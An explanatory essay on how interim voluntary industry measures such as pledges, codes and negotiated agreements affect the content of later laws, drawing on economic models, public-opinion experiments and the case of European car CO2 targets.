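# How interim voluntary measures shape the content of the legislation that follows them

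## What interim voluntary measures are and how their effect on a law can be judged

An interim voluntary measure is a code, pledge, agreement or programme that firms follow without legal compulsion before a law on the same matter applies. Industries have adopted such measures on car emissions, tobacco advertising, chemicals, children's safety online and, most recently, the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the laws that followed closely resemble the earlier measure, others go well beyond it, and in some industries no law followed. Observers disagree about how much the voluntary measure affects the result. *Beyond Government* (Haufler, 1998) noted that some think self-regulation replaces government action and others think it complements it. Haufler suspected that the answer differs by industry and thought that nobody yet knew enough to tell.

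Lawmakers codify a voluntary measure when they turn its terms into legal duties. *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation*, a survey of corporate codes from around 2001, describes an early example. In the sixteenth century, European merchants wrote their own rules for exchanging money and goods and for settling disputes, and the rulers of the new nation states later took over much of this merchant law.

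### Five kinds of measure

The simplest interim voluntary measure is a firm's own policy. Frontier AI safety frameworks began as such policies, in which developers publish how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. A firm can change its policy at any time unless a law restricts this.

A trade association code applies to the members of an industry. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which Canadian chemical producers started in 1984 after a series of major accidents in the industry. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) found that industry codes typically set qualitative aims and do not provide for monitoring or sanctions.

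In a negotiated agreement, the government and an industry settle the terms together, and the government usually promises not to legislate unless the industry misses its target. Dutch agreements are binding because each firm signs a contract that a civil court can enforce, while German ones are gentlemen's agreements. *The Rise and Fall of Voluntary Agreements in German Environmental Policy* (Töller, 2013) shows that most German agreements came out of intense bargaining between government and industry, although officials and companies described them for years as the industry's own unilateral commitments. A measure's official description is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it was negotiated.

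A government can also write a voluntary code itself and let firms decide whether to join, as the European Union did in 1993 with its Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme. Firms that register must review their sites and submit to an examination, and in return they may display a statement of participation.

The last kind is a temporary legal permission. Lawmakers suspend a prohibition for a fixed period, and each firm chooses whether to do what was prohibited. In 2021, for example, the European Union exempted messaging services from certain privacy rules so that they could keep scanning for child sexual abuse material. Because the permission expires, the legislature has to return to the subject.

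Co-regulation is a borderline case of a voluntary measure, in which an industry body writes or applies rules under powers held by a public regulator. There is normally a legal backstop, a public power that the regulator can use when the voluntary system fails.

### Taking a law apart

It makes more sense to compare a law with a voluntary pledge part by part than as a whole, because each part can match the pledge or depart from it: who is covered, what firms must do, any number attached to the duty, the exemptions, how compliance is verified, and the penalties. Some parts also matter more than others. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a lobby that wins on only 20% of the issues may still be very influential if those are the issues it cares about.

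One difference between a pledge and a law is coverage. The firms that signed German industry's 1995 and 1996 climate pledges to save energy accounted for a little over 70% of industrial energy use, while regulatory alternatives such as an energy tax would have covered all of it. Voluntary programmes also attract free riders, firms that benefit from a programme's reputation without meeting its requirements. A law that copies a voluntary code word for word but applies to everyone therefore still changes who is covered.

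A percentage means little without its unit, base year and deadline. German industry promised to cut energy use per unit of output by 20% between 1990 and 2005. The government had earlier announced a cut of 25 to 30% in total carbon dioxide emissions by the same year. The gap between these targets is wider than it looks, since a growing industry can meet a per-unit target while its emissions rise. The French aluminium company Péchiney promised to cut carbon dioxide from its energy use by 19% per unit of output, but it expected output to grow by 30%, so its total carbon dioxide emissions would rise slightly.

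Exemptions can matter as much as the main duty. Denmark's voluntary scheme was itself an exemption. Energy-intensive firms that joined paid a reduced carbon dioxide tax, and those that broke their commitments had to pay back what they had saved. Verification ranges from a firm's report on itself to a third-party audit, in which an independent body checks the firm's conduct or product. By the 1990s, Responsible Care required Canadian plants to admit assessment teams of four, two of them from outside the industry, while French plants reported on themselves. The heaviest penalty a trade association can impose is generally expulsion, which the Canadian association had never used by 1998. A statute that adds a fine can therefore be a very different instrument from such a code, even if it keeps every requirement.

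In the United States, a preemption provision, which makes a federal law override state laws on the same matter, can outweigh the law's other provisions. If Congress wrote an industry pledge into a statute but also overrode stricter state laws, firms in those states would have lighter duties than before.

### Two comparisons

Suppose an industry pledges to cut its emissions by 50%, and some years later the legislature passes a law requiring a 60% cut. Without the pledge, the law would have required 75%.

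The law is 10 percentage points stricter than the pledge but 15 points weaker than the counterfactual law, the law that would have been passed had there been no voluntary measure. The pledge's effect is the difference between the actual law and the counterfactual one, so critics will be right to say that it weakened the law by 15 points. A trade association will say that the pledge led to something better, but it will be comparing the law with the pledge rather than with the counterfactual law.

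The difficulty is that the pledge and the law are on paper and the counterfactual law is not. The same visible facts fit quite different histories:

| Pledge | Law | Law without the pledge | Law against the pledge | Effect of the pledge on the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 10 points stricter | 15 points weaker |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 10 points stricter | none |
| 50% | 60% | 45% | 10 points stricter | 15 points stricter |
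| 50% | 60% | no law | 10 points stricter | the law exists because of the pledge |

Two terms depend on the third column. Forestalling is taking voluntary action to prevent, delay or weaken a law. Political scientists often call this "preempting" regulation, which can be confused with federal preemption. Anchoring means that the law ends up close to the voluntary measure because lawmakers used that measure as their starting point. Matching figures alone don't show anchoring. If a law of 50% follows a pledge of 50%, both figures may come from the same engineering estimate, and the legislature might have chosen 50% without the pledge.

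Research on lobbying has run into the same problem. Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, reports that scholars have lately converged on preference attainment, a method that compares the outcome with what a group wanted. However, the closeness of the outcome to a group's position doesn't always reflect the group's influence. One study of the 1992 United Nations climate convention scored countries by how close the final text was to their positions, and the United States scored well below the European Union and Japan. Dür suspects that the method was at fault, because a country with an extreme position can shift the result a long way and still end up far from what it wanted. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) adds that judgments of success depend on whether the researcher accounts for the reversion point, the policy that stays in force if there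 is no agreement on a new one.

Firms may also pledge to do things that they do not want a law to require. In most of the German cases that Töller studied, business most wanted no rule at all, and preferred a voluntary rule to a statute. A law identical to a pledge could therefore be a defeat for the firms that made the pledge.

A weaker law does not always lead to a worse outcome, so a pledge's effect on the law is a separate question from its effect on emissions. Suppose the industry in the example emits 100 units a year, keeps its pledge for five years, and would have faced a law no sooner without the pledge. The pledge prevents 250 units of emissions before the law begins. The 60% law then allows 40 units a year, where the 75% law would have allowed 25. At 15 extra units a year, it takes almost 17 years for the weaker law to cancel out the pledge's savings.

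### Evidence about a law that nobody passed

A draft that predates the voluntary measure is the most direct clue to what the law would have contained without it. Germany has many such drafts, because its voluntary agreements usually began with a government proposal for a statutory rule, to which a trade association replied with a voluntary alternative. But a draft is an opening position, so ministers may ask for more than they expect to get, or leave out whatever they know the industry will fight. A draft can also fail for reasons unrelated to the voluntary measure, even when the measure appears to have forestalled it. The German government dropped a proposed ordinance on waste heat in favour of the industry's climate promise, but by then the debate had lasted eight years, and writing technical rules for every type of plant had proven hard. Of Töller's 13 cases, this is the only one in which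 a statutory rule seemed unable to achieve its aim.

Other jurisdictions provide a second kind of evidence. Around the end of the 1970s Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden banned asbestos, while Germany negotiated agreements with its industry in 1982 and 1984 and adopted a ban only in the 1990s. The neighbours' bans do not establish what Germany would have done without the agreements, because it already had other reasons to hold back: pressure from industry, fear for jobs, and doubt whether a national ban would survive European trade law. Jurisdictions also copy one another. The German agreements on used batteries and scrap cars influenced later European rules, so the law of a member state that never had an agreement may still have been shaped by one made elsewhere.

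Researchers can use negotiating records, including minutes, letters, parliamentary debates and later interviews, to follow a clause from a code into a statute. Political scientists call this process tracing. Its weakness is that the testimony can be unreliable. In 1989 the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, told parliament that the government had chosen agreements on ozone-depleting gases because a ban would require a slow notification to Brussels, not because it was unwilling to stand up to industry. That may be true, but a minister who had given in to industry would have said much the same. Dür adds that lobbying behind closed doors leaves no record, and that officials who anticipate an industry's reaction may concede a point before anyone asks. Process tracing therefore tends to understate influence, whereas measures of closeness tend to overstate it. Dür recommends using both,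 but admits there is no settled way to reconcile them when they disagree.

Experiments come closest to showing what would have happened without a voluntary programme, because the researcher controls what people learn about it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that modest environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. Such answers are only indirect evidence of what a statute will contain, because legislators settle its text under pressure from lobbyists, deadlines and party discipline.

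### Which cases get into the sample

Even good evidence on single cases can mislead when combined, because voluntary measures tend to appear where legislation is already a threat. The German agreements made in response to a government proposal are one example. Another is a United States programme for metal finishers, who faced a credible threat of regulation when the programme began, according to Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*. Political scientists call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy", and Heritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, investigated whether European industries need it before they will regulate themselves.

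In a hypothetical case, ten industries face strict bills and ten face none. The threatened ten make pledges, and most of them later get strict laws. Because the threat led to both the pledges and the laws, a researcher who compares the two groups will find that industries with pledges get strict laws more often, even if every pledge softened the bill that prompted it.

Starting with the laws leads to the opposite error. A study of statutes and the codes that preceded them leaves out every industry where no statute followed because the code worked well or headed off legislation. Dür similarly argues that samples drawn from the European Commission's legislative proposals understate lobbyists' influence because they miss the initiatives that lobbyists stopped before the Commission decided on them.

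Töller avoided part of this problem by following whole regulatory histories, some over decades. Her summary table shows a later statute or ordinance in seven of the 13 histories and none in the other six. These figures cannot be generalized to German industry as a whole because she picked the most interesting and complex cases. The count is also rough, because the table has no entry after the 2000 agreement to phase out nuclear power, although the German parliament wrote that phase-out into law in 2002. The histories do show that a law following an agreement does not prove the agreement failed. Manufacturers of wood preservatives had already stopped using the toxic substance PCP when the government banned it in 1987. The ban created legal certainty and kept out imports.

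### Routes from a measure to a law

A voluntary measure can affect the text of a later law in several ways. It can raise or lower the demand for a strict law among voters, activists and officials. Lawmakers can adopt its numerical target in the statute, which is the simplest form of anchoring. They can also give a private code legal force through codification, co-regulation or a safe harbour, which treats firms that follow an approved private code as complying with the law. A programme can produce data and reporting routines that regulators later need to write or enforce a law. A temporary rule can become the starting point for negotiations over the permanent one. If firms break their promises, the result may be a stricter law or only a later one. Several of these effects may occur together in AI law, where company safety frameworks have already entered state and European rules and the federal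 pledges of 2026 may affect the bills now before Congress.

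## How voluntary action lowers or raises the demand for a strict law

People who want a strict law usually have to campaign for it, which takes time and money. If an industry has already cleaned up part of its pollution, they would gain less from a law, and some campaigns are no longer worth starting. But voluntary action can also make a strict law more likely by drawing attention to a problem or showing that it is cheap to solve. Economists have modelled both effects, and a few experiments have measured how support for a law changes when firms act first.

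### When a campaign costs more than it brings

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a three-stage model of forestalling that later economists have extended. First, the firms in an industry decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. They cannot reverse these cuts later, for example because they have built the cleaner process into their plants. Second, citizens see the cuts and decide whether to organise. If they do, they pay a fixed cost to inform themselves and agree on a strategy, and both sides then spend money on lobbying, which determines how much more the law will require. Third, the firms produce and sell their goods. The citizens are also the industry's customers, so a cut in pollution gives them a cleaner environment but also higher prices.

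Citizens stay out of politics when

U(V) ≥ U(T(V)) − m(V) − f

V is the voluntary cut, and T(V) is the total cut after a campaign adds a legal requirement to it. Each citizen spends m(V) on lobbying and pays f, a share of the cost of organising. U is the value of a given cut to one citizen, after subtracting the higher prices. The left side is the value of accepting what the firms offer, and the right side is the value of campaigning for more.

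An invented example shows how this works:

| For one citizen | Firms do nothing | Firms cut 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying out | 0 | 64 |
| Total cut after a campaign | 6 units | 7 units |
| Value of that cut | 84 | 91 |
| Lobbying cost | 12 | 7 |
| Organising cost | 20 | 20 |
| Net value of campaigning | 52 | 64 |

If the firms do nothing, citizens campaign and get a law requiring a six-unit cut. If the firms voluntarily cut four units, citizens gain no more by campaigning than by staying out, and no law is passed. The voluntary cut raises the value of campaigning from 52 to 64, because a campaign that starts from four units ends with a larger total cut, but it raises the value of staying out from 0 to 64.

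The firms gain as well. If cutting four units costs them 16 and cutting six costs 36, they save 20 by cutting only four, plus whatever they would have spent on lobbying. They may even cut more than the law would have required if this spares them an expensive political fight.

How much the firms cut voluntarily depends on what it costs citizens to organise. If that cost were 72 or more, citizens would not campaign even against firms that did nothing, so the firms would have no reason to act. If it were 12, campaigning after a four-unit cut would be worth 72, and the firms would have to offer more than four units. If organising is cheap enough, preventing a campaign can cost the firms more than fighting the law and complying with it, so they stop trying to prevent one. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that public money for consumer advocates can backfire, because it may replace cheap self-regulation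 with a political contest that leaves both sides worse off.

They also prove, more surprisingly, that citizens who let the firms forestall a law are better off than they would have been with the law and no voluntary action. In the example, citizens end up with 64 instead of 52, although the firms cut only four units instead of six. The voluntary cut puts citizens in a stronger position to campaign, so they would forgo a campaign only if that left them even better off. The proof assumes that lobbying by one side does not greatly change how well the other side's lobbying works, and that all citizens are identical. In reality, people who live next to a plant may lose a great deal when firms cut two fewer units, even if most people are glad to have avoided the campaign.

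Citizens sometimes campaign even after firms act voluntarily. In the example, this would happen if the firms cut four units but the organising cost were slightly below 20. The law would then add three units instead of six, for a total of seven. If the statute ordered three further units, it would look weaker than the six-unit law citizens would otherwise have got. If it set a standard of seven, it would look stricter, but firms would have to do the same under either wording.

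Firms find it harder to forestall legislation when they cannot coordinate. Each would prefer to let its competitors pay for the voluntary cut and still benefit from a milder law or none at all. A firm will still contribute if its own share determines whether a law passes, so some forestalling remains possible, but only when citizens' organising costs are fairly high. Maxwell and colleagues therefore think competition authorities should let an industry agree on pollution cuts. Their argument also helps explain why trade associations run so many voluntary programmes.

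### The test on toxic chemicals

If the model is right, firms should cut more pollution when the threat of a law grows. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in the American states between 1987 and 1992. Total releases fell by 40% in those years, although no regulation limited them. But manufacturers had to start reporting their releases in 1987, and in June 1989 the federal government published the first figures in the Toxic Release Inventory. In the model, this lowered f, because citizens no longer had to find out for themselves who was polluting.

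The economists measured the threat by membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents. Pollution may affect who joins such groups, so they first predicted each state's membership from factors such as education and voting, then compared that prediction with releases per dollar of goods shipped. One additional member per thousand residents was associated with a fall of 0.018 in this ratio, about 5% of the average. The effect is small, since one more member per thousand is a large increase on the state average of 2.2. Maxwell and colleagues call the result highly significant, but its t-statistic of 2.06 only just passes the usual 5% threshold.

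They also found that release rates had converged in all the states except Montana. They suggest that organising remained too difficult in Montana, which the Anaconda copper company had dominated for much of the century.

Pressure from investors, as well as the threat of a law, could explain the cuts. Konar and Cohen found that the firms whose share prices fell most when the government first published the figures later reduced their emissions more than their industry peers. Maxwell and colleagues cite this as a sign of a growing regulatory threat, but managers who want to reassure investors may cut emissions whether or not a law is coming.

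A similar doubt applies to the 33/50 Program, through which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked firms in 1991 to cut 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals in the inventory. Maxwell and colleagues thought the programme might have signalled a greater threat of federal regulation. However, none of the current and former EPA officials interviewed for *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) mentioned such threats as an important reason for creating programmes of this kind. By most accounts, 33/50 began when large polluters asked the agency to recognise cuts they were already making.

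The test is also limited to emissions. It does not cover whether any state legislature considered, dropped or softened a bill on these chemicals, so it supports the claim that threatened firms clean up but does not show how their clean-up affected the law.

### Bargaining over a law that may not pass

In this model, nobody promises the firms anything in return for their restraint. A government negotiating an agreement usually does promise them something, and the terms depend on what would happen if the talks failed. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements that firms join because of a legislative threat. In their model, the level of the agreement depends on the probability of a law, which they treated as fixed, and on which side has more bargaining power.

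Suppose each unit of pollution cut is worth 20 to the public, and cutting q units costs the industry q². The best law would require ten units, with a benefit of 200 and a cost of 100. If this law has a 64% chance of passing, the industry's expected cost is 64, so it will agree to cut up to eight units, which would also cost it 64. The regulator expects a net gain of 64 from trying for the law. Cutting four units provides the same net gain, because they are worth 80 and cost 16. Both sides therefore prefer any agreement between four and eight units to leaving the outcome to the legislature.

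The agreement would deliver eight units if the regulator had all the bargaining power and four if the industry had it. Trying to pass the law would deliver 6.4 units on average, so the agreement can be better or worse for the environment than the attempt to legislate. If the law's chance of passing falls to 36%, the agreement's range drops to between two and six units.

A regulator can improve a law's chances by gathering evidence and making the case to legislators. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) includes this effort in its model and lets the firm cut some pollution before talks begin. If the industry in the example has already cut four units, the law would add a net gain of only 36 instead of 100. The regulator then has less reason to push for the law, so the law is less likely to pass and the industry negotiates under a weaker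 threat. Fleckinger and Glachant therefore find that early self-regulation leaves society worse off when an agreement follows, but better off when the regulator can only legislate.

This result depends on the order of events. Fleckinger and Glachant point out that a 2003 model by Lyon and Maxwell leads to the opposite conclusion. In that model, the government first tries to pass a law and turns to a voluntary agreement only if the attempt fails.

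In Fleckinger and Glachant's main model, self-regulation changes how likely a law is to pass but not its content, since the regulator always proposes the ten-unit law. In a variant where the likelihood is fixed and the regulator can only influence how strict the law is, self-regulation makes no difference to social welfare. Their conclusions about early restraint therefore depend on whether the regulator works to get a law passed or to keep it strict, and most real regulators have to do both.

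The models so far assume that firms do what they agreed to do. Glachant dropped this assumption in a 2007 paper on non-binding agreements. Fleckinger and Glachant explain that when enforcement is imperfect, an agreement is possible only under certain conditions, whereas in their own model the two sides always reach one. The probability of a law can also depend on lobbying. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, green and polluter groups compete to influence the legislature. An agreement that improves welfare always emerges in that model, and it is more efficient than the pollution quota the groups are lobbying over.

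In 1995 German industry made a voluntary climate declaration, and in exchange the government shelved the waste heat ordinance and an energy tax it had been considering. Four years later a new governing coalition introduced an ecological tax on fuel and electricity anyway, with reduced rates for manufacturers. So the declaration at most delayed an energy tax. It is less clear whether it helped manufacturers get the reduced rates, because worries about competitiveness would have been an argument for them in any case.

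### Programmes that follow a failed law, and boycotts

Governments also set up voluntary programmes after a proposed law has failed. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. The National Association of Manufacturers helped organise 1,400 lobby groups against it. By June the proposal was full of exemptions, and the White House withdrew it. In October the administration presented a climate plan made up largely of subsidies and voluntary programmes. Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the plan held "no prospect of hammers or sticks" if the voluntary measures did not work.

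Lyon and Maxwell use this history to argue that such programmes are often weak tools, used when a stricter measure is politically out of reach. Firms join them for modest benefits, such as the case studies, free software and technical advice that Johnson & Johnson received. The tax had already failed, so the programmes did not forestall it.

Even the prospect of a voluntary programme can weaken a law. Lyon, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (2003), argued that an industry that expects the government to offer help and publicity if a bill fails will fight the bill harder and has less reason to clean up by itself beforehand.

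Activists can also pressure firms directly. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled how boycotts, self-regulation and public regulation affect one another over time. In their model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. When no regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits activists and harms firms. When a regulator is active, firms do so to avoid a public rule, and the effects are reversed.

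In an earlier version of the paper, Egorov and Harstad explain that when there is no regulator, activists keep up a costly boycott to make the firm give in. When there is one, activists start and continue boycotts to make regulation more likely. A boycott can therefore substitute for a law or be part of a campaign for one. Egorov and Harstad think their model fits the pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe.

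### Firms that want a stricter law

Some firms want a stricter law. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, studied two competitors, one of which can comply with a strict law more cheaply, perhaps because it owns the cleaner technology. A law requiring this technology would raise that firm's costs but would raise its rival's costs more.

This firm wants the law, but the government does not know how expensive the clean technology is. Suppose social welfare is 100 without the law. With the law, it would be 120 if the technology is cheap and 90 if it is expensive. The government should legislate only if it puts the chance that the technology is cheap above one third, since 120 × 1/3 + 90 × 2/3 = 100. At first it puts this chance at 20%, so it does nothing. The firm cannot persuade the government by saying that the technology is cheap, because it would gain from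 the law either way and so would say this even if the technology were expensive. Instead, it has to bear the cost of adopting the clean technology while its rival keeps using the dirty one.

If the government responds with a law, this pays when

π(dirty, dirty) − π(clean, dirty) < δ × [π(clean, clean) − π(dirty, dirty)]

In each pair of brackets, the firm's own technology comes first and its rival's second. The left side is the profit the firm gives up by going first, and the right side is the extra profit it earns once the law binds both firms. The weight δ can exceed 1 because the law may last much longer than the period before it.

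Suppose a firm earns 10 when it and its rival both use the dirty technology. If the clean technology is cheap, the firm earns 7 by adopting it alone and 14 once the law makes its rival adopt it too, so it gives up 3 before the law to gain 4 afterward. If the clean technology is expensive, these profits are 4 and 12, so the firm would give up 6 to gain 2. If both periods count equally, only a firm with low costs adopts the technology voluntarily. The government can therefore take voluntary adoption as evidence that costs are low and pass the law.

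Going clean is a less reliable signal of low costs when the later period matters more. If that period counts four times as much, a high-cost firm would give up 6 to gain as much as 8, so it has a reason to bluff by going clean. Denicolò shows that such a firm may do this some of the time. In the example, it can bluff up to half the time before the government stops responding, because up to that rate the chance that a clean firm has low costs is at least 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. Firms may therefore exceed the rules even when a stricter law would make society worse off, which Denicolò calls "over-overcompliance".

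Denicolò and Lyon both cite DuPont as an example. DuPont was the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its profit margins were low. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by 1999. After new scientific evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999, and in 1990 governments amended the treaty to end it by 2000. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes and gained more than any other firm. According to Lyon, many people credited its promise for the tighter rules. But governments had seen the same evidence and might have chosen a full phase-out without DuPont's example.

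Lyon distinguishes between an industry that acts together to avoid a law, as chemical producers did with Responsible Care, and a single firm that tries to get ahead of its competitors. The outcome often doesn't show clearly which of these happened. Denicolò notes that firms have often exceeded the rules shortly before the rules became stricter, which looks like successful signalling. But he accepts that it could also mean that firms tried to prevent a law and failed, or that the law would have been even stricter if they had done nothing.

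Early voluntary action can also give firms a financial interest in a law. By 2003 the aluminium producer Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level, and it decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation. It particularly wanted any law that handed out emission permits to take past cuts into account. The Bush administration had promised firms credit for early cuts if Congress ever made cuts compulsory. Lyon points out that such credits have value only if a law passes, so firms that expect them have a reason to support one. At the same time, the administration was pressing industries for voluntary pledges, which reduced the political demand for mandatory cuts.

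### What happens to public support

The models depend on how citizens respond to voluntary action, and experiments can test this directly. Malhotra and colleagues questioned activists, voters and government officials about six environmental issues: bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may harm bees, plastic packaging, and wind turbines that kill birds.

The questionnaire in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's (2018) supplement follows the same pattern for each issue. Respondents first said whether the government should adopt a strict measure, such as banning the sale of bluefin tuna. They answered again after reading that all tuna companies had voluntarily agreed not to fish in part of the waters where the species lives, and a third time after reading that only half the companies had agreed. The programme closed either 40% of those waters (strong) or 20%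 (weak). For plastic packaging, the strict measure was a ban on plastic containers, and the voluntary programmes promised either 70% or 30% recycled content.

A weak programme could be only somewhat stricter than existing law. On fuel efficiency, the strict measure would have required every new car to reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020. The weak programme was a promise that every car would reach 40, at a time when federal rules already required an average of 38 to 39 across new cars and light trucks. It went somewhat further than those rules because it set a minimum instead of an average.

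One sample of activists was 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, as members, donors or subscribers to its political alerts. The other came from people who had signed an online climate petition. The researchers emailed 10,710 of them, and 1,722 clicked through. Neither group is typical of the public, but the organising costs that matter in Maxwell and colleagues' model are those of activists.

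The number of firms taking part mattered more than how much they did. Malhotra (2019) reported simulations based on the experiment, in which supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when firms did nothing. This fell to 16% when all firms joined a weak programme and 4% when all joined a strong one. Malhotra concluded that greenwashing, or claiming environmental credit for very little, may work if a whole industry does it. These percentages are shares of simulated cases, not respondents. A fairly small change in opinion can reverse many close contests, so the fall from 68% to 16% does not mean that half the respondents changed their minds.

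In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that the effect appeared only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published article, they made the milder claim that the effect was strongest when all of them did. The experiment compared full participation only with half, so it cannot show whether 80% or 90% would be enough.

Complete participation in a voluntary measure is hard to achieve. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that has to meet a common target or face an emissions tax. They found that some firms have a reason to join even if others free-ride. If those firms meet the target, they might satisfy a government that cares only about the target, but voters who notice that much of the industry is doing nothing may still want a law.

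The experiment's results warrant some caution. Respondents had to imagine that the companies really took the promised steps, whereas in politics opponents would question whether they had. People who answer the same question three times may also guess that the researchers expect their answer to change, although Malhotra and colleagues tested for this.

The experiment offered only one strict measure per issue, which is a more serious limitation for predicting what a law will say. Someone who no longer wanted to ban bluefin tuna may still have wanted a law that closed 20% of the waters to every company. The experiment would count this person as no longer supporting regulation, but in a legislature they might support writing the programme into law. The officials' answers have the same limitation, because they concern one proposal and not how the officials would draft their own law.

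Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, examined whether support for a law changes when companies have already adopted the practice it would require, such as selling cage-free eggs or using wood from sustainable forestry. People might decide that companies are dealing with the problem and a law is unnecessary, or they might notice for the first time a problem that needs a law.

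Dana and Nadler found in two studies that company announcements could increase support for legislation, but the effect differed with people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators who want such a law could mention companies' support when explaining it to the public. A related American Bar Foundation project, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, examines whether McDonald's decision to stop selling eggs from caged hens makes its customers more willing to support a ban on the cages.

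The two sets of results concern different laws, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The strict measures that Malhotra and colleagues described went well beyond what the firms had promised, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already chosen to do. Voluntary action may make people more willing to require the current voluntary standard and less willing to go beyond it. Public demand would then centre on the industry's own standard, which would make anchoring more likely. Neither team tested this. A test would need to ask people about a law set at the level of the voluntary programme and another set clearly above it.

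## How a voluntary target becomes the number in a law: European car emissions

A number is the easiest part of a pledge to trace into a law, whether it limits emissions or sets a computing threshold for AI. In 1998 European car manufacturers promised that their average new car would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre by 2008. In 2009 the European Union passed a law that set the figure at 130 grams. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the pledge anchored the law, but a figure of 120 grams predates both.

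### Where the 140 came from

In March 1991 Klaus Töpfer, the German environment minister, announced that cars in Germany would use an average of five litres of fuel per 100 km by 2005, equivalent to about 120 g of CO2 per km. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) describes how the environment ministers of the other member states took up this figure and, in June 1996, made it the European Community's aim for new cars, to be reached by 2005 or by 2010 at the latest. They expected a voluntary agreement with the industry to achieve most of the reduction in emissions, with help from fuel-economy labels and taxes that favoured efficient cars.

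Milor used the archives of the French carmaker PSA, which include papers from ACEA, the European manufacturers' association. In 1997 ACEA offered 155 g by 2005, measured with the old test. A new test that came into force in 1997 raised measured emissions by about 9%, so the offer was equivalent to about 169 g. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, rejected it as business as usual. In February 1998 the Commission showed the firms its first ideas for a binding directive, including financial penalties, and told them it could not accept a target weaker than 140 g on the new test. ACEA offered 140 g three weeks later.

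The firms accepted this figure because they expected a directive to be worse. PSA's delegate in Brussels warned that the European Parliament wanted 90 g, and Renault thought that Parliament's involvement would make the outcome "uncontrollable". This fits Segerson and Miceli's model, in which an industry will agree to a stricter target when legislation is more likely. However, Deters (2010) argues in *Legislating on Car Emissions* that the Commission could not credibly threaten legislation, because neither its departments nor the member states agreed on binding limits. Both accounts may be right, because the archives show what the firms feared, not what governments would have passed.

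Either way, anyone who later used the 140 figure as a starting point for a law was using a minimum the Commission had set, not simply the industry's number.

### The promise and the shortfall

The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) includes the text of ACEA's pledge. The average new car emitted 186 g of CO2 per km in 1995, so the pledged 140 g was a 25% cut, about 70% of the reduction needed to reach 120 g. ACEA assumed that the pledge, as long as its members kept it, would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of fuel consumption or CO2.

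The members had to meet the target together, and official monitoring reports were not to give individual companies' results. Milor found that German manufacturers had insisted on a collective target because the makers of large cars feared being singled out as "black sheep". This made free riding easy, since the public would not find out which firms had done little.

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) warned that the Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress. Japanese and Korean manufacturers committed to the same target for 2009.

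By 2004 the average was 163 g, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* of February 2007. The industry had cut 23 g in nine years and had four years left to cut another 23 g. Engines had become more efficient, but ACEA's cars had also become about 15% heavier and 28% more powerful since 1995. The average was still 158 g in 2007, according to *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*, a notice from Zemo, a British transport partnership.

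### How the law worked

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) kept 120 g as the overall objective but required improvements to the car itself to bring emissions down only to 130 g. Other measures were supposed to cut the remaining 10 g. The Commission's candidates included better tyres, tyre-pressure monitors, more efficient air conditioning and biofuels.

The limit also depended on weight. For each new car, the permitted emissions in grams per kilometre were

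130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1372)

where M is the car's mass in kilograms and 1,372 kg is a reference mass that the law told the Commission to update from 2016. A manufacturer's target was the average of these values for all the cars it registered in a year, so it could sell some cars above their individual limits if others were far enough below.

A car of 1,472 kg, the average weight of DaimlerChrysler's new cars in 2006, is 100 kg above the reference mass, so its limit is 130 + 4.57, or about 134.6 g. For a car of 1,112 kg, Fiat's average, the limit is about 118.1 g.

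Deters lists average emissions in 2006 as 184 g for DaimlerChrysler and 144 g for Fiat, so the formula required cuts of about 49 g and 26 g respectively. A flat limit of 130 g would have required cuts of 54 g and 14 g. The formula therefore slightly reduced the cut required of the maker of heavy cars and almost doubled the cut required of the maker of light ones, although DaimlerChrysler still had to cut more.

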